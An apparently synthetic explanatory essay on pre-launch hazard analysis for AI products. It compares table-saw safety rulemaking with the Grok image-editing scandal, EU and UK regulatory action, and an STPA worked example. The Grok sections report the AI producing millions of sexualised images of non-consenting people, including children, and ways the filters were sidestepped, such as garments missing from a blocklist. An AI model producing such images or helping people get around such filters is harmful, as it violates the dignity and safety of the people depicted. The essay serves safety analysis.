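# Hazard analysis before the launch of a general-purpose AI system: what makes it adequate

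## What a hazard analysis is, and what often takes its place

A hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a product could lead to harm, their causes and the safeguards against them, supported by evidence and ending in a written conclusion. Manufacturers of machinery and medical devices have long worked this way. A developer can do the same for a general-purpose AI system, a product built on a model that can do many kinds of task, such as a chatbot, an image generator or an agent that carries out work on a computer. The analysis should come before launch, while the developer can still change the product or hold it back.

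Instead of a hazard analysis, companies often rely on a clause in the terms of service that forbids harmful use, or on a sign-off by their own staff. Both take less work and are useful, but working through a full analysis of something simpler than a chatbot makes it easier to see what they lack.

### The terms, on a table saw

A table saw has a motor-driven blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the operator pushes the wood into it by hand. American regulators spent about fourteen years considering whether to require table saws to protect a finger that touches the blade. The public record of that work contains nearly every part of a hazard analysis.

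A harm, or loss, is an outcome that must not happen, such as injury, death, abuse or theft. With the saw, it is an amputated finger. ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), defines harm more narrowly, as injury to health or damage to property or the environment. Two international standards bodies wrote the guide for people who draft safety standards.

A hazard is a state of the system that leads to harm in bad enough circumstances. A saw is in such a state whenever its blade spins with nothing between it and a hand. ISO/IEC define a hazard more loosely, as a potential source of harm, which would make the blade itself the hazard. The definition based on states is more useful to a designer, who can't remove the blade but can make it stop when it touches a finger.

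A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by which steps and with what resources. Security engineers usually have an attacker in mind, but the person who causes a saw injury is more often the owner, who removes the guard to see the line of the cut, leaves it off, and a week later reaches across the running blade for a piece of wood. Sawing without the guard is a foreseeable misuse, a use that the developer did not intend but could have predicted. ISO/IEC tie the idea to "readily predictable human behaviour", including that of children and elderly people. They concede that many suppliers will think such a customer is using the product wrongly, but they want designers to plan for that customer anyway.

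Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. An acceptance criterion is a condition, set before testing, that the residual risk must meet for launch to go ahead. For the saw, the regulators' proposed criterion was that the blade cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a test finger.

### The steps in order

The analyst starts by drawing the system's boundary. If the boundary around a table saw includes only the motor and the blade, the analysis will miss injuries to the operator's hand. ISO/IEC therefore begin with the likely users, including vulnerable people, and anyone else the product affects, and they follow the product from installation to disposal. Boundaries also go out of date. After the US Consumer Product Safety Commission published a draft rule on table saws in 2017, cordless saws spread through the market. The commission's revised proposal, *Safety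 Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (Federal Register, 2023), updated the definition of a table saw to clearly include battery-powered models.

The next part is a list of harms, with some measure of how severe and how common each one is. The commission's staff estimated that hospital emergency departments treated about 30,000 blade injuries in a typical year between 2010 and 2021. A closer study of 2017 put that year's figure at 26,500, of which about 61% were lacerations, 21% fractures and 11% amputations. Manufacturers in established sectors usually plot each risk on a grid of severity against likelihood, as Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) describe in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, and use a risk-acceptability policy to decide which squares they will tolerate. A product that nobody has bought yet has no injury record, but ISO/IEC warn that a missing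 or short record of accidents does not imply a low risk.

A list of hazards is shorter than a list of injuries, because a single hazardous state can lead to many different injuries. Engineers have methods that keep the search for hazards from depending on who takes part. One is STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), in which the analyst looks for unsafe actions by whatever controls a process.

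The analyst then traces each hazard back to its causes. For table saws, this step changed the conclusion. From January 2010, the industry's voluntary standard called for a better, modular blade guard on every new saw. The commission's staff looked for a resulting fall in injuries but found no statistically significant change up to 2021, either in the total or per 10,000 saws in use. This evidence is limited, because the staff did not allow for changes in how people used their saws, and the larger models last for more than twenty years. Accident studies give more direct evidence. According to the 2023 Federal Register notice, users removed modular guards for the same reasons as the old ones, to see better or to make certain cuts. The manufacturers' trade group examined 299 accidents and reported that over half of the injured people whose saws had a modular guard had removed it. Consumer Reports'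 *Consumer Comments on CPSC Table Saw Special Study* (2019) reports that the guard was not in use in 23,600 injuries in 2017, 89% of the total. These figures show that injuries usually happen when the guard is not in use, but they do not measure how well a guard protects when it is on, because they leave out people who saw without one and are not injured.

A safeguard that the operator can remove and leave off gives poor protection against that path. By 2023 several firms had built saws that detect a hand and react. SawStop's system stops the blade on contact and lets its momentum carry it down, and a Bosch model used a small explosive charge to drive the blade out of the way. Felder marketed a system that senses the hand before contact and pulls the blade under the table in milliseconds.

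The next step is testing against the 3.5 millimetre limit, which the commission's staff based on the severity of injury. UL, an American standards and testing organisation, had identified 4 millimetres below the surface of the skin as the line between a cut that heals simply and one that needs serious medical attention. The staff subtracted half a millimetre because their test probe lacked the outer layer of skin. A limit based on the best saw on sale would only have ranked saws against each other. The staff then drove a conductive rubber probe into the spinning blade at one metre per second, eleven times on each of two saws. The SawStop cut between 1.5 and 2.8 millimetres deep, and the Bosch between 1.8 and 2.5. Cuts grew deeper in proportion to the height of the blade, so the staff required the test to be run at the highest setting.

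The speed of the probe represents how fast a hand is assumed to approach the blade. The notice puts the likely speed of a hand at no more than 0.368 metres per second, well below the probe's speed. However, that estimate came from Stephen Gass, one of the SawStop associates who had petitioned for the rule. The commission's own 2017 study also supported the choice of speed, because the blade had not pulled the hand in in about 57% of cases. The evidence for battery saws was thinner. The staff had shown only that the frame of a modified cordless saw could survive the sudden stop, and they labelled that test a proof of concept.

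After the tests, the analyst states the residual risk. A saw that passes can still cut a finger 4 millimetres deep, counting the outer skin that the probe lacked, and deeper if the hand moves faster than the probe did. If that risk is more than people will tolerate, ISO/IEC have the designer reduce it further and assess it again. Pouget and Zuhdi add that manufacturers in regulated sectors must show that their safeguards match the state of the art and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

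After the analysis, someone decides whether to act on it. The commission expected its rule to prevent or lessen about 49,000 injuries a year, with a net benefit of between 1.28 and 2.32 billion dollars. In the Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule*, the manufacturers objected that the price of a saw would more than double. The only commissioner to vote against the proposal complained, in a statement that the CPSC published, that a company with more than 100 patents on the technology had asked for the rule, which might create a monopoly. On 29 September 2025 the commission withdrew the proposal, so the 3.5 millimetre limit never became a requirement. The commission's notice in the Federal Register (2025) contains no new finding about injuries, only the statement that it no longer intended to issue a final rule. A sound analysis does not dictate the decision, but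 anyone judging the withdrawal can look up the injury estimate that the commission had.

Analysts of AI systems follow the same steps, but they can't take a machine-learning system apart and check each component against its specification, as engineers can with a conventional program. They have to find out what the system does by testing it, as Pouget and Zuhdi explain, and tests are a poor guide to situations that nobody tried. Waymo and Cruise had evaluated their driverless cars over more than a million miles, and unacceptable accidents still happened. AI developers therefore put much of their effort into red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system behave harmfully. When the concern is someone with bad intentions, testers try to measure uplift, which is how much more that person achieves towards the harmful goal with the AI system than without it. Developers usually report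 the results in a system card, a published account of a new model's tests and safeguards. A few have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Grading the harm is also harder. The EU's AI Act covers injuries and also damage to fundamental rights such as privacy. Pouget and Zuhdi found in 2024 that existing risk-management standards, including those for AI, required companies to set criteria for acceptable risk but gave them no meaningful guidance on how to do so.

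### Safe design first, then guards, then words

ISO/IEC rank safeguards in order of priority. Inherently safe design comes first, which means changing the product so that the hazard disappears or shrinks. Guards and protective devices come next, for hazards that design cannot reasonably remove. Information for the user, including instructions and warnings, comes last. The machinery standard ISO 12100 (ISO, 2010) covers the same groups of measures. The order is based on experience that measures built into the product tend to keep working, while even well-designed guards can fail or be defeated by users, and users may not follow instructions. ISO/IEC also state that information for use "shall not be a substitute" for correct design and guarding.

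The saw's removable guard belongs to the middle group and the warning label to the last. The blade-stopping system is a borderline case. ISO/IEC count a change in a product's "operating characteristics" as safe design, but an engineer could reasonably call the system a protective device. Its classification matters less than the fact that it protects an operator who has not read the label and has removed the guard.

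AI products have safeguards in each group. A developer who removes dangerous material from the training data, or leaves out a feature, is changing the design. Training the model to refuse, or running a classifier (a second program that screens requests and answers), is closer to fitting a guard. All of these are technical controls, safeguards built into the product that prevent, detect or stop a harmful act whether or not the user follows the rules. An acceptable-use policy, the part of the terms of service or licence that sets out what users may not do, belongs with the instructions and warnings.

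A usage policy is arguably weaker than most warnings. A saw owner who ignores the warning label still wants to keep his fingers, but someone who sets out to defraud a pensioner with a chatbot wants the harm to happen, and a policy against fraud gives him no reason to stop that the criminal law hasn't already given him. Unlike a warning label, a usage policy can carry a penalty, because the company can close the account of a user who breaks it. But the company first has to notice the breach, and for that it depends on monitoring, which is a technical control.

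### What studies of acceptable-use policies found

The widest survey so far, Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), is already dated. It covers the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and counts 127 distinct prohibited uses. Anthropic's policy had 69 of them, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute, in the United Arab Emirates, had six. All 30 developers banned content that breaks the law. Beyond that, the lists varied for reasons that seem to have little to do with any study of hazards. Twenty-six explicitly banned disinformation or misinformation, 21 named harm to children or child sexual abuse material, and four mentioned content that encourages eating disorders. Klyman suspected that some developers were responding more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm.

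A longer list of banned uses did not indicate more control over how a model was used. Developers who released their models' weights, so that anybody could download and run them, banned 24.5 uses on average, against 20 for developers who kept their models on their own servers. One possible explanation, according to Klyman, is that a developer who often cannot enforce a ban loses little by adding another. He also points out that closed developers could not fully enforce their bans, because users had found many ways around refusals and filters.

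In a shorter post under the same title, Klyman reported that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when they did. Those ten are the companies that Stanford researchers had scored in a 2023 transparency index, so the proportion may not hold for the other developers in the survey of 30.

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT, as presented to EU customers on 6 November 2025. Two annotators answered the same set of questions about each service. All six companies made users solely responsible for ensuring that outputs followed the rules, and also made them liable for those outputs. None of the companies accepted liability for outputs or offered guidance on how users might meet their responsibility. All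 six reserved the right to suspend or terminate the accounts of users who broke the rules, without explaining which breach would lead to which penalty.

The user controls only what they type, but the output also depends on the model and on the hidden instructions that the company adds to every conversation. Pandit and colleagues consider such terms potentially unfair under EU consumer law, though this is their reading and not a court's. Their study covers only contracts, and a company with one-sided terms may still have excellent filters. All six contracts mentioned automated filtering, but none described how it worked, so the terms are not evidence that the filters are good.

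The arrangement fails most plainly with people who are a danger to themselves. Klyman grants that a company might reasonably hold a user responsible for deliberately spreading self-harm content, but it makes no sense to do the same to someone who is thinking of self-harm and turns to the chatbot for help. Strict enforcement can also penalise outside safety research. According to the research that Klyman cites, none of seven major developers comprehensively exempted researchers from its policy, so outsiders who tested a model for dangerous behaviour risked losing their accounts.

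Usage policies are still useful. A policy gives users notice of what the company forbids, and most people have no wish to do those things anyway. It also gives the company grounds to limit or close an account and, as part of a contract or licence, a basis for legal action. Klyman expects business customers to comply because their lawyers will insist on it. Some developers also use the policy as a specification for technical work. OpenAI reported that for GPT-4 it had reduced the training material that its usage policies ruled out and had trained the model to refuse certain requests. In that case, the protection comes from the changes to the model. When Klyman wrote, he found that the EU's AI Act required developers to disclose their policies to the authorities and to firms that build on their models, but did not require developers to enforce them.

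### Why a company needs internal review, and why it needs more

Internal review is approval of a launch by the company's own staff, without an outside check. Every company needs it. Before launch, only the staff have full access to the product and can alter it, so a hazard they miss will probably reach the public. Somebody also has to be answerable for each risk. Pouget and Zuhdi describe how product manufacturers document who is responsible for each step and how they judged the risk, then keep monitoring after the sale and update the file when they find a new risk. An outside expert who arrives two weeks before launch cannot provide that accountability and continued monitoring.

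Internal review is weak partly because the reviewers work for a company that wants to launch the system, and partly because people who built a test together tend to overlook the same flaws in it. Outsiders also can't tell from an approval alone whether staff examined a thorough analysis or almost none.

The saw record has a small example of what an outsider adds. The commission's 2017 draft described the probe's movement towards the blade as "radial". Bosch pointed out that a manufacturer could take the word literally, bring the probe in at an angle, get a shallower cut and pass the test. The commission struck the word out. Bosch was not neutral, having lost the right to import its own saw in a patent dispute with SawStop, but access to the test method and a motive to look for faults were enough for it to find this one.

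### Six questions for any launch

The same questions apply to a published system card, a company's account after something goes wrong, and a launch about which the company has published nothing.

1. Was the hazard named? "Misuse" does not name one. "The chatbot gives lethal doses to a user who has said that he wants to die" does.
2. Was the path to harm traced, from a particular person or failure through each step to the injury?
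3. Was the product tested as it would be used, with serious effort? For the saw that meant the blade at its highest setting. For an AI system it means the product that customers will get, with its tools and its filters, and testers who keep trying after the first refusal.
4. Does the safeguard work on people who ignore the rules?
5. Were the findings and their limits written down, including the tests that nobody ran?
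6. Could the result stop the launch, and did anyone outside the company check it?

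## Grok's image editing: banned in the terms, possible in the product

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. By January 2026 xAI also owned the social network X, and xAI is now called SpaceXAI. People use Grok in its app, on its website, or by writing to its account on X, which replies publicly. In August 2025 xAI added a Spicy Mode for adult content, TechSpot reported.

On 29 December 2025, X gave its users a feature for altering real photographs, according to The Independent. A user could take a picture of somebody else and type "remove her clothes", one of the prompts SpaceDaily quotes. This misuse took a single step and needed no skill. Websites had made fake sexual pictures of real people for years, so anyone listing the hazards of a photo editor would have thought of this one early.

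### Rules and controls in the first three weeks

On 31 December Musk posted two Grok pictures, one of himself in a bikini and one of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. Users then flooded Grok's account with requests to strip the women and children in photographs or pose them sexually. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 311,762 images from the account in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December. Some of the people pictured were actresses or musicians, and others seemed to be everyday users of the site. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* describes a bikini added to the corpse of a woman whom an immigration agent had killed days earlier, and a swastika bikini added to a photograph of a Holocaust survivor.

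X had a rule against asking Grok for illegal material. Its spokesperson said that a user who did so would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". TechSpot lists those consequences as removal of the content, permanent suspension of the account and, where necessary, work with the police and local governments. All of these come after the image exists, and usually after other people have seen it. Grok's account went on carrying out thousands of such requests, so the product had no working control to block them. The rule also covered only illegal material, and a fake picture of an adult woman in a bikini is not illegal everywhere, even if she objects to it.

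The rule treats the user as the person who uploads the image. But in this case the user typed a sentence, and the company's software made the picture and published it from the company's account. Pandit and colleagues found that the consumer terms of six other chatbots also assign responsibility to the user. That is hardest to defend when the product also publishes the image.

By 3 January, Grok's account had posted, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported this as Grok's statement. The chatbot writes much of that account's content, so the post is weak evidence of what xAI's staff knew.

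X introduced its first restriction on 8 January, according to Conger and colleagues, or 9 January, according to The Independent. It limited image generation on the site to people who paid for certain premium features, and the number of images fell sharply. A payment requirement deters casual users and perhaps makes the rest easier to identify, but the hazard remained because subscribers could still type the same request and get the same picture.

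On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer let anyone prompt it for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". In the same period the company declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, "non-consensual nudity, and unwanted sexual content". This rule is broader than the one about illegal content, and for the first time X had a technical control to go with it. The control was narrower than the rule because it blocked a type of clothing on one of the three ways to reach Grok, while the rule concerned whether the person in the picture had consented.

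The company gave reporters little else. X and xAI did not respond to Conger and colleagues, and AFP received an automated reply from xAI that read "Legacy Media Lies", as quoted by LexisNexis. On 6 January, X's head of product wrote that the site had just seen the highest engagement in its history, without mentioning the images.

### How many images, and how anyone knows

The most widely quoted figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit group that campaigns against online abuse. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) explains that CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted publicly on X in the eleven days from 29 December, and sorted it with the help of AI. An image counted as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear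 or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images, or 65% of the sample, were sexualised, and that 101 of these probably showed children. Scaling up to the full set gives an estimated 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 of children.

Both totals are estimates and are not precise to the last digit. Sampling error matters little for the larger total, since by the usual formula it is about 30,000 images either way. It matters more for the images of children, because that estimate is based on only 101 images in the sample. Even if every image in the sample was sorted correctly, the true number of these images could easily be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000.

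Classification is a bigger source of doubt than chance. Software made many of the judgements, including whether a person looked like a child. The definition of a sexualised image includes swimwear, so Musk's joke picture of himself would count, and the CCDH did not state how many of the people in the images had not consented, as SpaceDaily notes. Three million is therefore an estimate of sexualised images and probably overstates the number of abusive edits. The estimate for images of children needs the same caution. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that users generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. This treats an estimate as a minimum and assumes that every picture in a category that includes swimwear would meet the legal definition.

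Conger and colleagues made a separate count. They used one AI model to find pictures of women among 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January and another to judge whether those pictures were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised images of women. This is lower than the CCDH's figure partly because it leaves out men and children. Both groups estimated more than a million using different samples and models, so one classifier's mistake is unlikely to explain the scale. The CCDH is not neutral about Musk, since he sued it in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the case, and his appeal was pending in January 2026.

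By comparison, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people held 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. The harm per item is not the same, since the forum held videos that were probably more explicit than most of Grok's pictures. But people had to find the forum before making videos for it, while X presented its tool to its entire audience.

### What still worked after the restrictions

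About a week after the 14 January announcement, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A filter based on a list of garments will miss any garment not on the list. They also reported that the restrictions did not apply to Grok's app or website, where users could still generate sexual images in private. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and reports child abuse images, had already found that people were using the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator.

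In a more direct test of consent, Reuters reporters found that Grok still generated sexualised images of people even when the user stated outright that the subjects had not agreed, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. It is hard for a system to tell whether a stranger has consented, but that difficulty doesn't explain this result, because the user had told Grok that the subjects had not.

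On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, although X had promised consequences for illegal uploads, including removal.

None of these checks includes a success rate, the share of attempts that got through, so nobody can tell whether the block of 14 January stopped nine requests in ten or half of them, or whether a later update improved it. The table-saw testers could report eleven cuts on each saw because they had settled the probe, the speed and the depth limit beforehand. An equivalent test here would need a fixed set of photographs that the testers may lawfully use, a fixed set of requests worded in many ways, and a limit agreed in advance.

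### The duty to assess a feature before launching it

X already had a legal duty that comes close to a hazard analysis. Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, require very large platforms such as X to identify, assess and mitigate the "systemic" risks that come from how their service is designed and works. Those risks include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, harm to minors and serious damage to people's physical or mental well-being. Platforms must do this each year, and before deploying a feature that would have a critical impact on their risks, they must also carry out a separate assessment and send it to the European Commission.

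On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings on whether X had diligently assessed and mitigated the risks of putting Grok's functions into the platform, and whether it had sent the ad hoc report before deployment (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission said the risks "seem to have materialised". It also widened an investigation, open since December 2023, into the software that chooses which posts people see, because X was moving to a system based on Grok. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine X up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

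heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* states as a fact that X made no assessment before it integrated Grok. The Commission has not found that; it is what the proceedings are meant to establish. heise online also explains why the Commission chose this law. The AI Act did not yet fully apply, so the Commission had no direct hold on Grok as an AI system and went through the platform that carried it. It decided against immediate measures because X had repeatedly tried to adjust its filters, which counts somewhat in X's favour.

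Much will depend on whether the harm was foreseeable. MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* argues that it plainly was, since sexual images of people who have not consented are among the best-documented misuses of generative AI. On this view X should have looked for bad images before launching at scale, though it did not have to foresee or prevent every one. X's best reply may be that the editing tool only added a function to an existing product, since Grok had been generating text and images on X since 2024. A fourteenfold rise in images within days suggests the tool was a bigger change than that, but a regulator has to judge what X should have expected on 28 December, before it had those figures.

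The duty also has limits as a safeguard, because the platform writes its own assessment. The Commission receives it, but the Commission's description of the duty doesn't give it a veto over the launch. A company could submit a poor assessment and release the feature the same day. Investigators could, however, later compare the dated assessment with what happened.

### What X's own risk reports contain

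X has published annual risk reports under the same law. Vergnolle examined three of them and found that none mentioned or assessed Grok as a possible risk. She argues from corporate law that the reports should have covered Grok, because each of its three forms is either part of X's service or a system related to it. Her full study is forthcoming, and X may dispute her reading. But analysts who leave the image generator out of scope have no reason to examine how it might alter photographs.

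She found a second problem inside that boundary. One of the reports called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item" on the ground that X had controls in place. Most of the reports' discussion of protecting minors concerned age checks and what children can access on the site, which treats the child as a viewer. In the Grok case the child was the person in the photograph, who might have no X account, and no age check would have helped. Vergnolle does not date the low rating. If X wrote it before December 2025, it could not have accounted for the editing feature, though Grok was already generating images.

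According to Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, X acknowledged in its 2026 report that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but treated this mostly as a risk from images made elsewhere and then brought to the site. X's reports now mention the hazard, but they largely omit the path that led to harm in January, in which X's own tool makes the image and X's own account posts it. Scott and Jahangir add that many of this year's auditors declined to judge matters that regulators were investigating, which removes one outside check where it would be most useful.

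It is unclear how much work went on inside the company. According to internal documents reported by the Washington Post and cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. If the staffing figure is right, so small a team could hardly have tested each new feature on X, in the app and on the website, although its size does not prove what anyone did or failed to do. A lawsuit alleges that xAI left out "industry-standard guardrails", and others allege that it trained Grok on child abuse images. Vergnolle concludes that, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value, the company removed its guardrails or never built them. This is an accusation about motive, on which the Commission has made no finding.

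Outsiders also had trouble checking for themselves. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh writes for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch that X blocked the group's research into sexual AI images on the site. He says the problem goes well beyond Grok and includes posts that invite readers to see a neighbour without clothes. X's published record offers no clear yes to any of the six questions, though the Commission may hold documents that would change this.

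### Ofcom's investigation

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened its own investigation of X in January 2026 under the Online Safety Act. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). Nine months later, Ofcom had not reached a provisional view. On 14 October, it said it had gathered extensive evidence and would now decide whether X had met its duties (Ofcom, 2026). If it sees reasonable grounds to think that X failed, it will send X its provisional findings, and X can respond before a final decision. X did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment on the update.

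Ofcom has been examining how X assessed the risk of illegal content on its platform, how easily users could report such content, and how X decided what to do with the reports. The first question is close to the Commission's. Investigators also found that accounts not verified as belonging to adults could sometimes open pornography that X had marked as adults-only. After X changed its service, Ofcom dropped that part of the case but continued to monitor the age checks.

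The investigation never covered the separate Grok app and website because the Act does not fully cover chatbots, so Ofcom dealt with them through talks with the company. According to Ofcom, the company blocked people at the time from using standalone Grok to make or view images of real people in clothing such as bikinis. That seems to conflict with Conger and colleagues' finding on 22 January that the app and website still produced sexual content. The block may have come later that month, or it may have covered less than Ofcom's wording suggests. Since then, SpaceXAI has also stopped people with British internet addresses from generating, viewing or sharing pornographic images through Grok, and has stopped its companion chatbots, including Ani, from having sexually explicit conversations with users in the UK.

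The company could have built these technical controls earlier, since it added some of them within weeks of a regulator's first call. Ofcom obtained them without legal power over the standalone service, so it would have little recourse if the company removed them. A control that depends on a British internet address also does not protect people elsewhere.

### The EU ban on "nudification" tools

After the outcry over Grok, EU lawmakers amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) to prohibit AI systems that undress people. The new rules have applied since 2 December 2026. One bans systems that make or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent to that particular use. Another bans systems that make child sexual abuse material.

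A developer can break the rules by selling a tool intended to make such images. The rules also cover general-purpose products such as Grok. A company may not put one on the EU market if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and it lacks reasonable and adequate technical measures and other safeguards to prevent them reliably. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) summarises this as a requirement that providers have adequate technical safeguards before they offer the system.

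Under the regulation's preamble, "adequate" safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. They must allow for foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get around them that need no major technical change to the system. When someone reports a way past the safeguards, the company must correct it as far as is reasonable. The preamble's examples include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abuse. They also include "usage restrictions", so a ban in the terms of service might count towards compliance. Judging by the evidence from January 2026, however, a ban alone would not meet the requirement to demonstrably prevent such images.

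Anyone who checks whether a system can produce child abuse images risks committing a crime if it does. Lawmakers also addressed this in the preamble, which states that the ban should not stop legitimate red-teaming to assess compliance where national law recognises a defence for it. A tester's protection will therefore vary between member states.

The ban excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity, so an edit that puts a clothed woman in an ordinary bikini would probably remain lawful under the AI Act. Such edits were a large part of what users asked Grok for in the January scandal and of what the CCDH counted. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* cites a fake picture of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini as an example of the images that led to the ban. The exclusion does not apply to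 the separate rule on child abuse material, which has its own definition, and other laws may still protect an adult whose picture falls outside the ban.

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they kept nudification apps off their services. It also published draft guidelines on the ban, open for comment until 8 January 2027. Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the ban's first day, according to a count by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, cited by UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet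 appointed the authorities that would act against these sites.

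## How a structured analysis of an image-editing feature would run

After January 2026 it was clear what X should have looked for before releasing Grok's photo editor, but developers preparing a launch need a way to find hazards without hindsight. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) examined the safety frameworks that leading AI developers had published. Some mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but he found no description of a systematic search for hazards. Companies may do more than they publish, but he argues that without a systematic search, nobody can be very sure that staff have found all the important hazards.

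Mylius proposes STPA, which engineers already use on aircraft, cars and railways. Older methods mostly look for parts that break, but STPA also covers accidents in which every part works. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Its software had to shut off the engines as soon as the legs touched the ground. The leg sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. This was normal for the sensors, but the software's requirements didn't mention it, so the software shut off the engines 40 metres up. A photo editor that undresses a stranger is a similar case, because the model has made the edit the user asked for and no part has failed.

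STPA has four stages. The analyst decides which losses to prevent and which hazards lead to them, draws a diagram of who controls what, works out how each controller's actions could lead to a hazard, and looks for reasons a controller might act that way. The example below is the author's own and uses an invented product. A user uploads a photograph of one or more people and types instructions for changing it. The service returns the edited picture, which the user can post to a public feed with one click.

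### Harms and hazards

Leveson and Thomas have the analyst list everyone with a stake in the system, ask what each of them values, and turn each value into a loss. For a photo editor, that list has to include the person in the photograph, who may not be a customer at all. Three losses are enough for an illustration:

- L1: An adult suffers sexual humiliation through a picture that they never agreed to.
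- L2: A child suffers sexual abuse through a picture.
- L3: Someone loses money, work or reputation because other people take an altered photograph for a real one.

Each hazard is a state of the whole service, with the losses it can lead to in brackets:

- H1: The service shows someone a sexualised picture of an identifiable adult who has not agreed to it [L1].
- H2: The service produces a sexualised picture of a child [L2].
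- H3: The service displays an altered photograph of a real person with no sign that anyone altered it [L3].

The handbook's rules exclude "the filter breaks" from this list because it is only one cause of a hazard, and an analyst who starts from one cause tends to overlook the others. They also exclude "the service holds a photograph of a person" because, although that state could lead to harm, the product can't work without it. Leveson and Thomas rule out the word "unsafe" as well, since the list is supposed to define what unsafe means. "The service produces inappropriate content" has the same fault because it leaves "inappropriate" undefined.

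The analyst writes the first requirements by restating each hazard as something the service must prevent. For H1, the service must not show anyone a sexualised picture of an identifiable adult who has not agreed to it. Another requirement is that if the service does show such a picture, somebody must find out and withdraw it before it spreads. Neither requirement mentions a filter, because the handbook advises against naming solutions this early in case the team overlooks better ones.

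The wording also settles policy questions. H1 covers a picture of a stranger in a bikini, which the EU's ban on nudification tools probably does not. A company may choose a broader or narrower definition, but testers need to know which before they start.

### Who controls what

The drawing in the second stage, called a control structure, shows who or what makes decisions (the controllers), what each controller can do, and what information it gets back (the feedback). The image model is the process the controllers control, although training can also make it refuse requests.

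| Controller | What it can do | What information it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Product owner | Choose which edits to offer, set how strict the checks are, restrict the feature or switch it off | Test results, daily counts of refusals and complaints |
| Request filter | Refuse a request or pass it to the image model | The user's words and the uploaded photograph |
| Output check | Block a finished picture or release it | The finished picture |
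| Posting function | Publish a picture on the public feed | The output check's verdict |
| Complaints desk | Remove a picture, suspend an account | Reports from users and from people in the pictures |

Leveson and Thomas remark that the drawing alone can make flaws obvious, and here it shows two. The first is that H1 depends on whether the person in the photograph agreed, but no controller gets that information before the picture exists. The team has to change the design, for example by refusing all revealing edits of identifiable people, or by allowing them only when the service has confirmed that the user is the person in the photograph. The second is that the person in the photograph can reach only the complaints desk, and only after seeing the picture. If the user keeps the picture private, the desk will probably never hear of it.

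*Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* reports that Google's trainers often find missing or inadequate feedback when they introduce STPA to a new team. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, describe a program that automatically reduced the computing capacity reserved for services that were not using all of it. In 2021 the program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, and it scheduled a cut. It delayed the cut for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but it never notified anybody, and the cut caused a significant outage. The engineers had designed the calculation carefully but had given much less care to the information going into and out of it.

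### Where the terms of service fit

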